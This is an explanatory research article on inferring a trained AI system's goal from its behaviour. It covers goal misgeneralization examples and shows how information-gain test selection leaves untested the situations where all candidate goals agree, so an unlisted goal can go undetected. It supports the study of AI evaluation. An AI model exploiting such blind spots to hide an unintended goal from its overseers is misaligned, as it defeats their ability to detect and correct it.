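# Untested situations where every candidate goal hypothesis predicts the same behavior

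## What is being tested when a system's goal is inferred from its behavior?

Inferring an AI system's goal from its behavior means putting the system in various situations, recording what it does, and asking which goal best explains the record. Developers often work this way because they can't read the goal directly from the trained system. In reinforcement learning, for instance, a program acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward when it does well, and adjusts itself to collect more. The developers choose the reward, but the program may end up pursuing a different goal, and the most obvious way to find out is to watch what it does.

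A sensible investigator lists the goals a system might have and runs the tests on which those goals predict different behavior. A test on which they all predict the same behavior has zero expected information gain, meaning the investigator can't expect it to reduce uncertainty about the listed goals. But if the system's actual goal is missing from the list, the untested situations could be the ones that would reveal it, even if every result so far has looked reassuring.

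### The mouse and the cheese

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to steer a mouse through computer-generated mazes to a piece of cheese. The layout changed from maze to maze, but the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the researchers moved the cheese to random spots, the mouse ignored it and still navigated successfully to the upper right corner. The network had learned to solve mazes, but with the wrong destination.

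In every training maze, "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" call for the same moves and earn the same reward, so even a longer training record could not show which goal the network learned. Which one it learns depends on its inductive bias, the tendency of a particular network and training algorithm to pick up some patterns more readily than others. Langosco and colleagues expected networks to usually learn goals that rest on simpler features than the intended one, or that are rewarded more often.

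The overlap doesn't have to be perfect, either. When the researchers let the cheese vary within a region around the corner, the mouse kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. But in a platform game where the coin was normally at the right-hand end of the level, placing it at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. The amount of variety needed seems to depend a lot on the environment.

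Langosco and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations of *goal misgeneralization*, a term that came from Rohin Shah and colleagues. A system misgeneralizes its goal if, after some aspect of its environment changes, it still acts capably but earns little of its training reward $R$ and appears to optimize some other reward $R'$. To distinguish this from mere confusion, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the system's path $\tau$ through the new environment. The path has probability $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ if an agent pursuing some reward function produced it, and $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ if a mechanical rule with no goal did. Goal misgeneralization requires low reward in the new environment and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average.

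*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) classes Langosco and colleagues' definition as only semi-formal because it leaves "low reward" undefined. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, by Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), gives a newer definition, which requires the agent to be optimal for the training objective throughout training and then, in new conditions, to be optimal for some other objective while doing very badly by the original. "Very" is not obviously more exact than "low". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has a looser definition, in which a model draws incorrect general lessons from its training data, and distinguishes this from cases where developers reward a poor stand-in for what they want. The mouse is an example of incorrect lessons, because it was rewarded for reaching the cheese, which was exactly what the researchers wanted.

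### Which situations can tell two goals apart

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, needed a precise way to say which mazes expose a wrong goal, since they were comparing training methods that do or don't seek such mazes out. They use a similar maze, with the cheese usually in the top left corner. A *level* $\theta$ is one particular maze, with its walls, cheese and starting point. A policy $\pi$ is a complete rule for acting, and $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ is the total reward, with later rewards counting for less, that the policy can expect in level $\theta$ under goal $R$. Let $R$ be the true goal (the cheese) and $\tilde R$ the proxy goal (the corner). The level is *proxy non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal:

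$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

It is *distinguishing*, for a chosen constant $C \ge 0$, if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than $C$ short of the best achievable result under the true goal:

$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta) \not\subseteq \{\pi : V^{R}(\pi;\theta) \ge \max_{\pi'} V^{R}(\pi';\theta) - C\}$$

With $C = 0$, every level is either distinguishing or non-distinguishing. With a larger $C$, some levels are neither, because pursuing the proxy there reduces performance on the true goal, but never by more than $C$. A maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing. Moving the cheese out of the corner usually makes the maze distinguishing, but not if the mouse's only route to the corner passes over the cheese.

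This definition treats the two goals differently, in a way that suits a trainer better than a tester. A trainer wants to know whether a level ever penalizes a mouse for wanting the corner. In a maze with no cheese, no policy can earn anything under the cheese goal, so every policy is trivially optimal for that goal and the level counts as non-distinguishing. Yet a tester would learn something about which goal the mouse has by watching it in this maze, because the corner goal predicts a trip to the corner and the cheese goal predicts nothing in particular.

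Friedl and colleagues instead use a symmetric condition, under which a training environment is ambiguous between two goals if both have the same set of optimal policies under every training distribution. They prove that if a training procedure could produce any agent that is optimal throughout such training, it could produce one that pursues the other goal outside training, provided the goals diverge badly enough somewhere. The proof shows that this can happen but not how often, since real training procedures favor some of the agents that fit the training over others.

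The same difficulty had come up earlier in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to recover an agent's reward function from its behavior. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) set aside differences between reward functions that never affect behavior, such as doubling every reward. They use the term experimental unidentifiability for the remaining problem, in which two reward functions both fit the behavior so far but predict different behavior in some other environment. In their example, an agent in a small grid always takes the shortest path to a square $x$. Only $x$ may be rewarding, or another square, $y$, may carry a smaller reward, and the agent passes through it whenever doing so doesn't lengthen the path. When the walls are moved so that $x$ is at least 11 steps away and $y$ at most 4, the agent goes to $y$, which shows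 that $y$ is rewarding too.

### Candidates and regions

A *test situation* is a setting in which the investigator can place the system and record what it does. A *candidate goal* is a hypothesis about what the system pursues that is precise enough to predict its behavior in a given test situation. The *candidate list* contains all the candidate goals the investigator is considering, each with a weight equal to its current probability.

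To be precise enough to test, a goal hypothesis must include assumptions about what the system believes, and presumably about how competent it is. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that chooses treatments to maximize a known measure of success. The paper constructs two internal models of the disease that fit everything observed of the system. If the patients also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure, the system prefers one treatment under the first model and the alternative under the second, although its goal is the same in both cases.

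Write $V$ for the set of candidates still in play and $h(x)$ for the behavior that candidate $h$ predicts in test situation $x$. The *disagreement region* contains the situations for which at least two of these candidates predict different behavior, and the *agreement region* contains all the others:

$$\mathrm{DIS}(V) = \{x : h(x) \ne h'(x) \text{ for some } h, h' \in V\}, \qquad \mathrm{AGR}(V) = \{x : x \notin \mathrm{DIS}(V)\}$$

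The notation comes from the theory of classifiers. *Effective Version Space Reduction for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) gives both definitions, for hypotheses that fit all the labels collected so far. As test results rule out candidates, the disagreement region can only shrink, so the agreement region grows. Once only one candidate remains, the agreement region covers every situation.

Ignoring the agreement region is justified in the original setting. *Activized Learning* (2011) describes algorithms that ask for a label only where the surviving candidates disagree. The surviving set is certain to contain the truth, so any answer that all the candidates share must be correct. Amin and Singh have a comparable guarantee because they start from every possible assignment of rewards, within fixed limits, to the squares of the grid. With complete freedom to redesign the environment, they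 can recover any reward function that isn't constant to within an error $\varepsilon$, using a number of experiments that grows only with $\log(d/\varepsilon)$ for $d$ states. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists the strong assumptions behind such results: full observability, an agent that optimizes and generalizes perfectly, and an observer free to design environments.

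An investigator who lists candidate goals by hand has no such guarantee, because what gets tested depends on which goals somebody thought of. In the platform game, Langosco and colleagues noticed that "move right" and "move to the wall at the end" both fitted the behavior they had seen. They made the end wall permeable, and the system went straight through it all 114 times it got there. This was a good test, and they ran it because they had thought of both goals.

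### Tested and untested agreement

In situations like those in training, all the candidate goals predict the same behavior, because any candidate that didn't fit the recorded behavior would have been ruled out. This is *tested agreement*. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, makes a related observation about hypotheses on what motivates powerful AI systems. The proposed motives range from bundles of context-dependent habits to an almost arbitrary long-term goal. Proponents of each hypothesis can say that an AI with that motive would behave in ways that training rewards. Tested agreement is little help in deciding which candidate is right, but the investigator at least knows how the system behaves in those situations.

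In new situations, where nobody has observed the system's behavior, the candidates may agree only because they share assumptions. This is *untested agreement*, and it could hide an unlisted goal. Having many candidates agree is not strong evidence here, because ten goals that all ignore the same feature of a situation amount to one assumption that the feature doesn't matter. $\mathrm{AGR}(V)$ doesn't distinguish this from agreement based on observation, since it is defined only by the candidates' predictions and not by where those predictions came from.

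A system can have consistent preferences even in situations far from its training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents, each to seek a single colored shape in a maze, or one shape and then another. They then gave the agents a choice between two objects, for all 276 pairings of 24 objects, some in a color or shape that no agent had met in training. The training objective did not constrain these choices, but in about 90% of the held-out pairs, a single score per object correctly predicted which one an agent would choose more often. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted after the second, so a list of candidate goals based only on the latest training objective would have missed part of what these agents pursued.

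In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese placed anywhere in a five-by-five area at the upper right of a maze. In some test mazes the network went to the cheese, in others to the corner, and in a few to neither. Across about 5,000 mazes that forced a choice, predictions based on three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the fork, were 82.4% accurate about whether the network would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. What the network pursued therefore varied with the maze's layout, and an investigator who considered only "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" would have had no true hypothesis to choose.

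### A maze with an exit

A small hypothetical maze illustrates the difference between tested and untested agreement. The cheese is either in the corner or elsewhere, and an exit beside the corner is either shut or open. Of these four test situations, training used only the one with the cheese in the corner and the exit shut. The investigator considers two candidate goals, "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner", and gives each a weight of one half.

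| Test situation | "Go to the cheese" predicts | "Go to the corner" predicts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in corner, exit shut | Corner | Corner | Tested agreement |
| Cheese in corner, exit open | Corner | Corner | Untested agreement |
| Cheese elsewhere, exit shut | Cheese | Corner | Disagreement |
| Cheese elsewhere, exit open | Cheese | Corner | Disagreement |

Under Abdel Sadek and colleagues' definition, both situations with the cheese in the corner are non-distinguishing for this pair of goals, including the untested one with the open exit. Both goals predict the same behavior there only because neither involves exits.

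Suppose the mouse wants to leave the maze whenever it can, and goes for the cheese only when it can't. Its training record would be the same as that of a mouse that only wants cheese. With the exit open, it would leave without the cheese, whether the cheese was in the corner or elsewhere. The investigator does have a reason to try an open exit with the cheese elsewhere, so an unlisted goal would have to be more specific than this one to go undetected by both disagreement tests.

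## Why do tests chosen for information avoid situations where the candidates agree?

In the maze with an exit, an investigator who picks tests by expected information gain will never put the cheese in the corner with the exit open. Both candidates predict a move to the corner, so the test's expected information gain is exactly zero bits. The formula gives zero whenever all the candidates predict the same behavior, whatever the candidates are and however they are weighted.

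### How much a test is worth

In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed judging an experiment by how much uncertainty it is expected to remove, as Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024) recount in *Optimal experimental design*. He measured uncertainty by Shannon entropy. If candidate $i$ has weight $w_i$, and $G$ stands for the system's goal, the entropy is $H(G) = -\sum_i w_i \log_2 w_i$, which is one bit for two equally weighted candidates and zero when one candidate has all the weight.

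Let $P_i(y \mid x)$ be the probability that candidate $i$ gives to behavior $y$ in test situation $x$. The pooled prediction is the weighted average of the candidates' predictions:

$$\bar P(y \mid x) = \sum_i w_i P_i(y \mid x)$$

If the investigator runs the test and sees $y$, Bayes' rule gives candidate $i$ a new weight:

$$w_i' = w_i \, \frac{P_i(y \mid x)}{\bar P(y \mid x)}$$

A candidate therefore gains weight if it gave $y$ a higher probability than the pooled prediction did.

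The expected information gain is the entropy before the test minus the average entropy after it. This is also the mutual information $I(G;Y \mid x)$ between the goal and the behavior $Y$, meaning how much knowing one would reduce uncertainty about the other. The drop in entropy is the average of $\log_2(w_i'/w_i)$, and Bayes' rule turns that ratio into $P_i/\bar P$:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(x) = H(G) - H(G \mid Y, x) = I(G;Y \mid x) = \sum_i w_i \sum_y P_i(y \mid x) \log_2 \frac{P_i(y \mid x)}{\bar P(y \mid x)}$$

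The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of candidate $i$'s prediction from the pooled prediction, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A test's value is therefore the weighted average of these divergences.

No divergence can be negative. For any positive number $t$, $\ln t \le t - 1$, with equality only at $t = 1$. Putting $t = \bar P / P_i$ and summing over the behaviors that candidate $i$ considers possible gives

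$$-D(P_i \,\|\, \bar P) = \sum_y P_i \log_2 \frac{\bar P}{P_i} \le \frac{1}{\ln 2} \sum_y (\bar P - P_i) \le 0$$

The divergence is zero only if $P_i$ and $\bar P$ assign the same probability to every behavior. So the expected information gain is zero exactly when every candidate with positive weight matches the pooled prediction, which means they all make the same prediction.

A test has zero expected information only if the candidates assign the same probability to every outcome. If two equally weighted candidates both predict that the mouse will reach the corner, one with 95% probability and the other with 80%, the test still provides about 0.04 bits of information on average.

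An informative test reduces entropy only on average, so a particular result can also leave the investigator less certain than before. This can't happen in the agreement region, because $P_i = \bar P$ there and Bayes' rule leaves the weights unchanged whatever the system does.

A different measure of information would not help either. Huan and colleagues describe minimal requirements, due to Ginebra, for any measure of the information in an experiment. One is that the measure must be zero when the outcome is independent of the unknown quantity. If the unknown quantity is which of the listed goals is true, the outcome of every test in the agreement region is independent of it, so any measure that meets the requirement gives those tests a value of zero.

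### Committees and rival models

Query by committee is a machine learning method for choosing which unlabeled examples a person should label. The learner keeps several models and requests labels for the examples on which they disagree most. *Active Learning in Physics* (2023) measures disagreement by the average KL divergence of each model's prediction from the committee's average prediction. *Unsupervised Active Learning in Large Domains* (2013) includes a version that weights each model by its probability, which gives the formula for expected information gain. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022) explicitly states that the two are the same, so the proof above also covers this form of query by committee.

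An older form of the score, used in *Committee-Based Sample Selection for Probabilistic Classifiers* (2011), counts votes. Each model votes for one label, and the score is the entropy of the votes, scaled to run from zero when all the models agree to one when they all disagree. This overlooks slightly more cases than the KL version does, because the 95% and 80% candidates would cast the same vote. The learner can then select every example that scores above some threshold, or select examples at random, each with a probability proportional to its score. Even random selection never picks an example on which all the models agree, because its score is zero.

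Statisticians choosing between regression models have a separate tradition, which goes back to work by Atkinson and Fedorov in 1975. Their criterion, T-optimality, favors designs that make a wrong model fit badly; *Optimal discrimination designs* (2009) describes it as making the sum of squares in a lack-of-fit test large. The experimenter holds one model fixed, with predicted mean $\eta_1(x)$, and lets the rival adjust its parameters $\theta_2$ to imitate it as closely as possible. If $\xi(x)$ is the share of measurements taken at $x$, the experimenter chooses $\xi$ to maximize

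$$T(\xi) = \min_{\theta_2} \sum_x \xi(x)\,[\eta_1(x) - \eta_2(x, \theta_2)]^2$$

which is why *Robust T-optimal discriminating designs* (2013) calls it essentially a maximin problem. For more than two models, *Bayesian T-optimal discriminating designs* (2014) gives a version with a weight $p_{ij}$ for each pair. When the models have no parameters left to adjust, a single test at $x$ is worth $\sum_{i,j} p_{ij}[\eta_i(x) - \eta_j(x)]^2$. A sum of squares can't be negative, and this one is zero exactly when every pair with positive weight predicts the same mean.

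### Goals as the hypotheses

In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) used expected information gain to choose questions about what a designer wants. For each question, the designer picks, from a few reward functions, the one that would make her agent behave best in a training environment. The algorithm uses her answer to update its weights on a million possible true rewards, then chooses the next question with the highest expected information gain. In tests with simulated designers and 20 questions each, this did much better than choosing questions at random. Active selection also mattered more as the questioning went on, probably because a random question was unlikely to reduce the little uncertainty that remained.

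This advantage depends on the true reward being among the candidates. In the paper's example, Alice wants an agent to buy plane tickets, but she forgets to penalize overnight flights because her agent never wrongly chose one in training. The algorithm discovers that she dislikes them by offering her two reward functions that treat overnight flights differently. It can do so because the candidate rewards include overnight travel as a feature. If no candidate had included it, Alice's answer to a question about overnight travel alone would have had the same probabilities under every candidate, so the question would have given no information about which candidate was right.

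Alice is a person answering questions and the investigator's subject is a trained system, but the formula applies to both because it requires only candidates that assign probabilities to behavior.

*Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Melo and Lopes, 2013) describes an earlier algorithm that also starts with a finite, weighted list of rewards and asks an expert to show the right action in a chosen state. In its simpler form, the algorithm chooses the state where the most popular action gets the smallest weighted vote, so a state where all the rewards agree comes last. Melo and Lopes also consider a list with a reward for every possible policy. Nothing learned in one state then carries over to another, so every state needs sampling, and active selection is unlikely to save more than a negligible amount of data. The savings come from using a restricted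 list, because its rewards agree about many states, which then don't need checking.

Later work follows the same principle. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) chooses the starting point of each demonstration by its expected information gain about the demonstrator's reward. In a small grid with three kinds of terrain whose penalties are unknown, nearly all the information comes from a few starting squares. A fuller paper, *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025), adds a rule based only on information about which mistakes a learned policy might make. Under this rule, a state isn't worth testing if two candidate rewards leave no doubt about which action is best there, even if they predict different behavior.

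*Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) trains language models to propose experiments and rewards each proposal according to its expected information gain over a specified finite set of hypotheses. The paper notes that this gain may differ from the gain over the full set of hypotheses of interest. A model trained this way gets no immediate reward for proposing a test on which the specified hypotheses agree, so it could learn to avoid such tests even when nobody computes their expected information gain any more.

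### The maze with a 5% slip rate

Suppose the mouse slips, failing to do what its goal calls for, in 5% of runs. When the cheese is outside the corner, a mouse that slips goes to the corner if its goal is the cheese, and to the cheese if its goal is the corner. When the cheese is in the corner, a slip is any failure to go there.

The candidates start with equal weights, so the pooled prediction in a disagreement test is 50% for each destination, an entropy of 1 bit. Under either candidate alone, the only uncertainty comes from slips, and the entropy is about 0.29 bits. The expected information from the test is the difference, about 0.71 bits. If the mouse goes to the cheese, the weight on "go to the cheese" rises to 0.95, and it rises further each time the mouse goes there again.

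| Results so far | Weight on "go to the cheese" | Value of another disagreement test (bits) | Value of a test in the agreement region (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0 |
| One for the cheese | 0.95 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Two for the cheese | 0.997 | 0.010 | 0 |
| Three for the cheese | 0.9999 | 0.0006 | 0 |

The 0.17 bits on the second line is an average over two outcomes. With probability 0.905, the mouse goes to the cheese again and the entropy falls from 0.29 to 0.03 bits. With probability 0.095, it goes to the corner, which returns the weights to one half each and the entropy to 1 bit.

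After two results that favor the cheese, the odds are 361 to 1, which most investigators would consider conclusive. But a third disagreement test should still provide some information, as should a fourth and a fifth. An investigator who follows the rule will therefore keep rechecking a nearly settled question and never try the situation in which nobody has seen the mouse.

Planning several tests ahead doesn't usually change this. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* also considers rewarding a test for the later information it makes possible. Some tests have this value, such as one that unlocks a new part of the maze. But an ordinary test in the agreement region leaves the weights unchanged, so the investigator faces the same choice as before with one fewer test left.

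### As candidates drop out

We can add a third candidate, "leave if the exit is open, otherwise go to the cheese", giving all three equal weight and ignoring slips. With the cheese in the corner and the exit open, two candidates predict the corner and one predicts the exit, so the test provides 0.92 bits of information on average. With the cheese elsewhere and the exit open, all three predictions differ and the test provides 1.58 bits on average. The investigator runs the second test because it is more informative, and the mouse goes to the cheese.

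The result eliminates the other two candidates, so the value of the test with the cheese in the corner drops from 0.92 bits to zero, although nobody has run it. Version-space methods, which keep every hypothesis that fits the data, also rely on the disagreement region shrinking in this way. Relying on it is safe here only if a mouse that ignores an open exit when the cheese is elsewhere would also ignore it when the cheese is in the corner. All three candidates have this assumption built in.

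Once a single candidate remains, its prediction is the pooled prediction, so every test is worth zero and an investigator who tests only for information will stop. When slips are possible, no candidate's weight ever reaches exactly zero, so the agreement region doesn't grow in the strict sense. But no test can be worth more than the entropy of the current weights. In the two-candidate maze, this limit falls from 1 bit to 0.29 after one result favoring the cheese and 0.03 after two, so an investigator who sets any minimum value for running a test will soon stop testing.

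The investigator may also not need to identify the exact goal. Huan and colleagues note that the expected information gain about a function of an unknown quantity never exceeds the gain about the quantity itself. If the only question is whether the system has the intended goal, a test that separates two unintended goals from each other, but neither from the intended one, does not help answer it.

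### A surprise that changes no weights

Suppose somebody tries the untested situation anyway, with the cheese in the corner and the exit open, and the mouse leaves. Under both original candidates, anything other than a trip to the corner had only a 5% chance, so Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by 0.05/0.05 and leaves it unchanged. The weights would stay the same even if the mouse left five times in a row, which has a probability of about 1 in 3 million under either candidate. An investigator looking only at the weights would remain 99.7% confident that the mouse wants the cheese.

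The five exits make the pooled probability $\bar P$ tiny. But $\bar P$ is the denominator in Bayes' rule for every candidate, so it doesn't affect how they compare. Because the weights measure only relative fit, the investigator has to use $\bar P$ to check absolute fit separately, for example by deciding in advance how improbable a series of results must be to count against the whole list. Without slips the problem would be obvious, because a single exit would have probability zero under both candidates and Bayes' rule would divide zero by zero. Allowing for slips is more realistic, but it also means that any surprising result can be explained as a slip.

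According to Huan and colleagues, using information gain to discriminate between models assumes that the true model is among those considered. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, similarly warn that how well the method works depends on how well the model matches reality, and that heuristics can work better when nobody can build an accurate model. A check of absolute fit could reveal that the candidates are all wrong, but it needs test results, and tests chosen for information supply none from situations where the candidates agree.

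### When the agreement region does get tested

Some investigators choose the test whose result they can least predict. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, write expected information gain as a difference between two entropies:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(x) = H(Y \mid x) - \sum_i w_i H(Y \mid x, i)$$

The first term is the total uncertainty about the behavior, and the second is the part that would remain if the investigator knew the goal. A rule that uses only the first term can give a high value to a test on which all the candidates agree, if they agree that the behavior is random.

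This makes no difference when the randomness is the same in every situation, as it is in the maze. But suppose both candidates allow a slip rate of 10%, instead of 5%, in the one untested situation where they agree. Its total uncertainty is then 0.47 bits, just above the 0.45 bits for a disagreement test after one result. The investigator would run the untested situation second and then repeat it forever, because its results never change the weights. Bajgar and colleagues found the same behavior in an existing rule of this kind. Their grid contained a "jail" square that the agent couldn't leave, where all actions were equivalent, so the demonstrator chose at random. The rule selected the jail for every demonstration, which provided no useful information, while rules based on information gain led to an optimal policy within ten demonstrations in all 16 trials. Choosing tests by total uncertainty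 does lead to situations where the candidates agree, but only those where they predict noise, and there's no particular reason to expect the results there to reveal an unlisted goal.

Candidates with adjustable parameters are a more useful exception, since they tend to disagree slightly almost everywhere. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) lets the reward be any weighted sum of known features, within limits, and chooses which of several environments to observe an expert in. An environment is informative to the extent that small changes in the reward would change the expert's behavior there. If a change in the reward wouldn't affect that behavior, no number of demonstrations in that environment can reveal it. With a continuous range of candidates, complete agreement about a whole environment should be rare. But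 every candidate uses the same features, so if exits aren't among them, no candidate's reward depends on exits.

Villin and colleagues also first observe the expert in every available environment in turn, because early estimates are too poor to show which ones are informative. In the maze, this would have put the mouse in front of the open exit at least once.

Uncertainty about a single parameter can be enough to get a situation tested even when the candidates agree there. Suppose the investigator considers slip rates of 1% and 10% equally likely in the untested situation and wants to know which is right. A test there is now expected to yield 0.032 bits, more than the 0.010 bits from a third disagreement test, so it is chosen third. If the mouse then leaves through the exit, the probability that the slip rate is 10% rises from 50% to 91%. The investigator has seen behavior produced by the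 unlisted goal but attributed it to a slip. If the investigator treats the slip rate as a nuisance parameter and counts only information about the goal, the test's expected yield is zero again.

Errors in calculating the gain can also lead to a test in the agreement region. The maze is small enough for exact calculation, but larger problems require simulation, and Rainforth and colleagues explain that the usual simulation method is biased for any finite number of samples. When all the candidates' predictions are known and identical, the method still gives exactly zero, since every ratio $P_i/\bar P$ is 1. Estimates for the disagreement tests are noisy. With 100 simulated runs, the estimated value of a third disagreement test would be negative about 29% of the time. If the two disagreement situations were estimated separately, both estimates would be negative about one time in twelve, and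 the investigator would choose a test in the agreement region because zero would be the highest estimate.

Finally, tests can tie. When every test is worth zero, an investigator who has to run one can choose any of them, including one in the agreement region. Ties matter in the disagreement region too. When the cheese is elsewhere, a test with the exit open and a test with it shut are both worth 0.71 bits at first, provided that slips work the same way in both. Their values stay equal after every result, so a program that always picks the first maximum on its list would never open the exit if the test with it shut were listed first.

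## When would an unlisted goal show itself only in those situations?

Suppose the mouse wants to carry cheese out of the maze, but only tries when the cheese lies close to an open exit. Otherwise it goes to the cheese and stays there. Neither "go to the cheese" nor "go to the corner" describes this, so the mouse has an unlisted goal. If "elsewhere" means well away from the exit, the four test situations look like this:

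| Test situation | "Go to the cheese" predicts | What the mouse does | Value before any tests (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in corner, exit shut | Corner | Goes to the corner | 0 |
| Cheese in corner, exit open | Corner | Takes the cheese out through the exit | 0 |
| Cheese elsewhere, exit shut | Cheese | Goes to the cheese | 0.71 |
| Cheese elsewhere, exit open | Cheese | Goes to the cheese | 0.71 |

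The investigator begins with a disagreement test, moving the cheese across the maze. Unless it slips, the mouse goes to the cheese in this test and the next two, which again raises the weight on "go to the cheese" to 0.9999. Opening the exit during these tests makes no difference, because the cheese is too far from it. A slip would lower that weight, but the investigator would respond with more disagreement tests, not with a test worth zero bits. So the investigator never puts the cheese in the corner with the exit open, which is the only test that would reveal this goal.

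The 0.9999 is a reasonable weight for "cheese" over "corner", but it doesn't distinguish wanting the cheese from wanting to carry it out, since every result so far is equally likely under both goals. If the unlisted goal had started with a 10% chance and the two candidates had split the rest evenly, the three results would have raised it to about 18%, because ruling out the corner makes every goal that fits the results more likely.

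Even in a situation where the unlisted goal would show itself, an investigator might miss it by stopping the observation too early. The mouse has to go to the corner to fetch the cheese, so a run that ends when it arrives would look exactly as both candidates predict. In the platform game that Langosco and colleagues used, for example, touching the coin ends the run, so an observer can't see what the system would have done next.

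### The condition for escaping detection

Let $u$ be the unlisted goal and $h^*$ the candidate that the test results end up favoring. The two depart from each other in the situations

$$D = \{x : u(x) \ne h^*(x)\}$$

Leaving slips aside, the unlisted goal is certain to escape disagreement-driven selection if

$$D \subseteq \mathrm{AGR}(V)$$

where $V$ is the set of candidates in play at the start. Every test the investigator chooses lies outside $\mathrm{AGR}(V)$, and therefore outside $D$, so every result is the one $h^*$ predicts. The results never count against $h^*$. As other candidates drop out, the agreement region can only grow, so $D$ stays inside it.

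The condition is sufficient but not necessary. A situation in $D$ can start in the disagreement region and leave it before anyone tests that situation. For example, if the list also includes "leave if the exit is open, otherwise go to the cheese", the first test eliminates that candidate, and the remaining candidates all predict the same behavior in the revealing situation, as before. An investigator can therefore list a goal about exits, test with the exit open, and still miss a different goal about exits.

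### When some of the departures fall in the disagreement region

Now suppose the investigator can place the cheese anywhere, including a spot three squares from the corner but still close to the exit. For this spot, one candidate predicts that the mouse will go to the cheese, and the other predicts that it will go to the corner. If the exit is open, the mouse instead leaves with the cheese. Neither candidate allows for that even as a slip, since a slip here only means going to the other candidate's destination, so a single result shows that the list is wrong.

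With a different mouse, every result could be one that some candidate predicts. Suppose the cheese is away from the corner, and the mouse goes to the cheese when the exit is shut but waits in the corner, beside the exit, when it is open. Tests with the exit shut then favor "cheese", and tests with it open favor "corner". After five of each, both weights are back at one half, and the whole series has a probability of about 1 in 4 million under either candidate. The investigator may notice the problem without calculating any probabilities, because a full bit of uncertainty remains after ten tests that should have settled the question.

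Robotics researchers have seen both outcomes with people instead of a mouse. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) tested a robot that infers what people want from how they guide its arm. Twelve people each moved a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table while keeping it away from their bodies. The robot's candidate goals combined three features: efficient movement, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop. None of these features involved the person's body, and in one arrangement no candidate goal explained the demonstrations well.

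In another arrangement, the person started from a different position, and some movements that kept the cup away from the person's body also kept it away from the laptop. From one of these movements, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop. Other people given the same instructions took the shortest path around their bodies and ignored the laptop, and their movements again fit none of the candidate goals. The missing goal was therefore visible only when avoiding the body didn't look like avoiding the laptop.

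The robot could recognize a bad fit because it estimated how closely the person followed each candidate. If $C_\theta(x)$ is the cost of movement $x$ under candidate $\theta$, the model is

$$P(x \mid \theta, \beta) \propto e^{-\beta C_\theta(x)}$$

The person moves at random when $\beta = 0$ and nearly always picks the lowest-cost movement when $\beta$ is large. If the most likely $\beta$ is low for every candidate, the robot can stop and ask for help. The slip rate could serve the same purpose in the maze. After the ten mixed results above, the best-fitting slip rate is 50% under either candidate, so neither predicts anything.

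Demonstrations can fit poorly even when the robot's candidate goals include the right one. When Bobu and colleagues asked people to keep the cup close to the table, which was one of the robot's candidate goals, most people lowered it gradually, while the robot's model predicted that they would move it straight down and then along the tabletop. Single demonstrations looked noisy, and the right candidate was clear only when all twelve were combined.

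*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper by the same group, describes how a system can misinterpret evidence when it compares its hypotheses with each other but doesn't check whether any of them is right. A woman pushes a robot arm to keep it away from her. The robot doesn't represent distance from people, but the push also changes the arm's height, so the robot learns to move closer to the table. The paper proposes comparing her push with the smallest one that would have caused the same change in height. If she pushed mostly sideways, she probably wanted something other than a change in height. An investigator who records how the mouse moves, as well as where it ends up, might catch a wrong explanation in the same way, but only in the situations that someone tests.

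This limits what more data can do. According to the 2020 paper, a robot with enough human input will eventually find that no hypothesis explains all of it. That would be true if the input kept coming from new kinds of situations, and the paper calls for research on how to ask for diverse input. But an investigator who collects a thousand disagreement tests with our mouse will find that "go to the cheese" explains them all, allowing for a few slips by the mouse.

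Even a goal that produces different behavior from the candidates in situations where they disagree can go unnoticed if testing stops early. Mini and colleagues' network reached the cheese in 71.4% of the forced-choice mazes. Over thousands of runs, that rate is clearly incompatible with either a cheese-seeker or a corner-seeker that errs 5% of the time. But if an investigator picked three of these mazes at random, the network would have about a 36% chance of reaching the cheese in all three. After those results, a fourth test would be expected to give less than a thousandth of a bit of information about which candidate is right, and the investigator might well stop.

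### Factors that none of the candidates mention

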